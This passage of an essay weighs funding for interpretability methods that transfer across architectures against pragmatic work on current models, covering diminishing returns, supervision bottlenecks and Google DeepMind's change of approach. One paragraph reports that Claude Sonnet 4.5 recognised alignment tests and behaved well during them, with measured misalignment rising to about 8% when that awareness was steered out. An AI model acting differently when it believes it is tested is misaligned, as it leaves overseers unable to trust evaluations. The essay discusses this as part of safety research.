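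The public count is therefore a lower limit on total research. Unpublished work could help a company check its own models, but an outside auditor would not benefit from tools that the company keeps to itself. Someone measuring whether outsiders have enough tools should count only work that outsiders can use. To estimate how prepared the companies are, a researcher could survey their staff, and should give a wide range if few reply.

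#### One more researcher

A funder usually needs to know how much one more researcher would add, which can't be worked out from the total alone. In many fields, each extra person adds less than the one before. If progress grew with the logarithm of the number of researchers, going from 10 to 11 would add nearly ten times as much as going from 100 to 101. These diminishing returns are the usual argument for working on neglected topics.

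Counting researchers can be a poor measure when something other than their number limits progress. People who hire for AI safety organisations report plenty of talented junior applicants but too few senior people to supervise them. In that case, an experienced researcher who could lead a team would add much more than another junior one. Access could be another limit, because outside researchers cannot study the internals of a new model if its developer keeps the weights closed.

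The value also depends on the project. Testing an existing general method on a second architecture may take a few months and has a clear result. Designing a method for architectures that don't exist yet could be much more valuable, but nobody can check it until those architectures exist. The demonstration list suggests that many projects of the first kind remain.

### The case for working on current models

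Even if architecture-general interpretability is neglected, researchers might do more good by applying simple tools to the models in use today. Barez and colleagues warn that spending too much on mechanistic interpretability could make AI systems less safe if it takes resources from measures that reduce risk sooner. They recommend that funders estimate how much a large investment would improve safety, and compare that with other uses of the money, before investing. Funders can compare different kinds of interpretability research in the same way.

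The argument for current models became more prominent when Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team dropped complete reverse engineering as its main goal. The team now starts with a safety problem, chooses a measurable proxy task for it, and tries the simplest methods first. The shallow review lists this approach as pragmatic interpretability.

Its supporters often cite Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Before releasing the model, Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests and found misaligned behaviour in 0% of cases. But the model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well when it did. Researchers then used a fairly simple tool, subtracting a steering vector for this awareness from the model's activations, and the measured rate of misalignment rose to about 8%.

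Researchers working on a concrete task also find out sooner when they are on the wrong track. The Google DeepMind team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and measured progress mainly by how well the autoencoders reconstructed activations. The team later concluded that it would have learned more, and faster, from practical tests. This problem is worse for architecture-general research, because someone designing a method for unknown future networks gets little feedback and could spend years improving a measure that turns out not to matter.

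If very capable systems arrive within a few years, they will probably resemble today's models more than some unknown design, so a tool that works on today's models is more likely to be useful on them.

Critics of the pragmatic approach reply that important discoveries often come from curiosity, and that nobody could have predicted their uses. If researchers choose only projects with a clear route to impact within a few years, they may never find the theory that would make interpretability reliable. Defenders answer that most progress comes from small, practical improvements, and that several of these together could substantially reduce the risk. The disagreement is partly about whether making AI safe requires a deep understanding of how it works, and counting papers or researchers can't settle that question.

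The conflict is smaller than it appears for architecture-general work. Many of the most capable open models in 2026 are hybrids, so applied work on current models increasingly has to deal with recurrent states as well as attention. A team that wants to detect test awareness could compare the same probe on a transformer and a hybrid, which would provide both the quick feedback that the pragmatic approach requires and evidence about whether the method transfers. Results from probing and steering Mamba suggest that the simple tools pragmatic researchers prefer are also among the easiest to transfer between architectures.

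This leaves out research on designs that nobody uses yet, where the pragmatic argument conflicts with the case for general methods. A funder could support a few such projects as insurance and expect each team to state what result on existing architectures would show that its project was failing.
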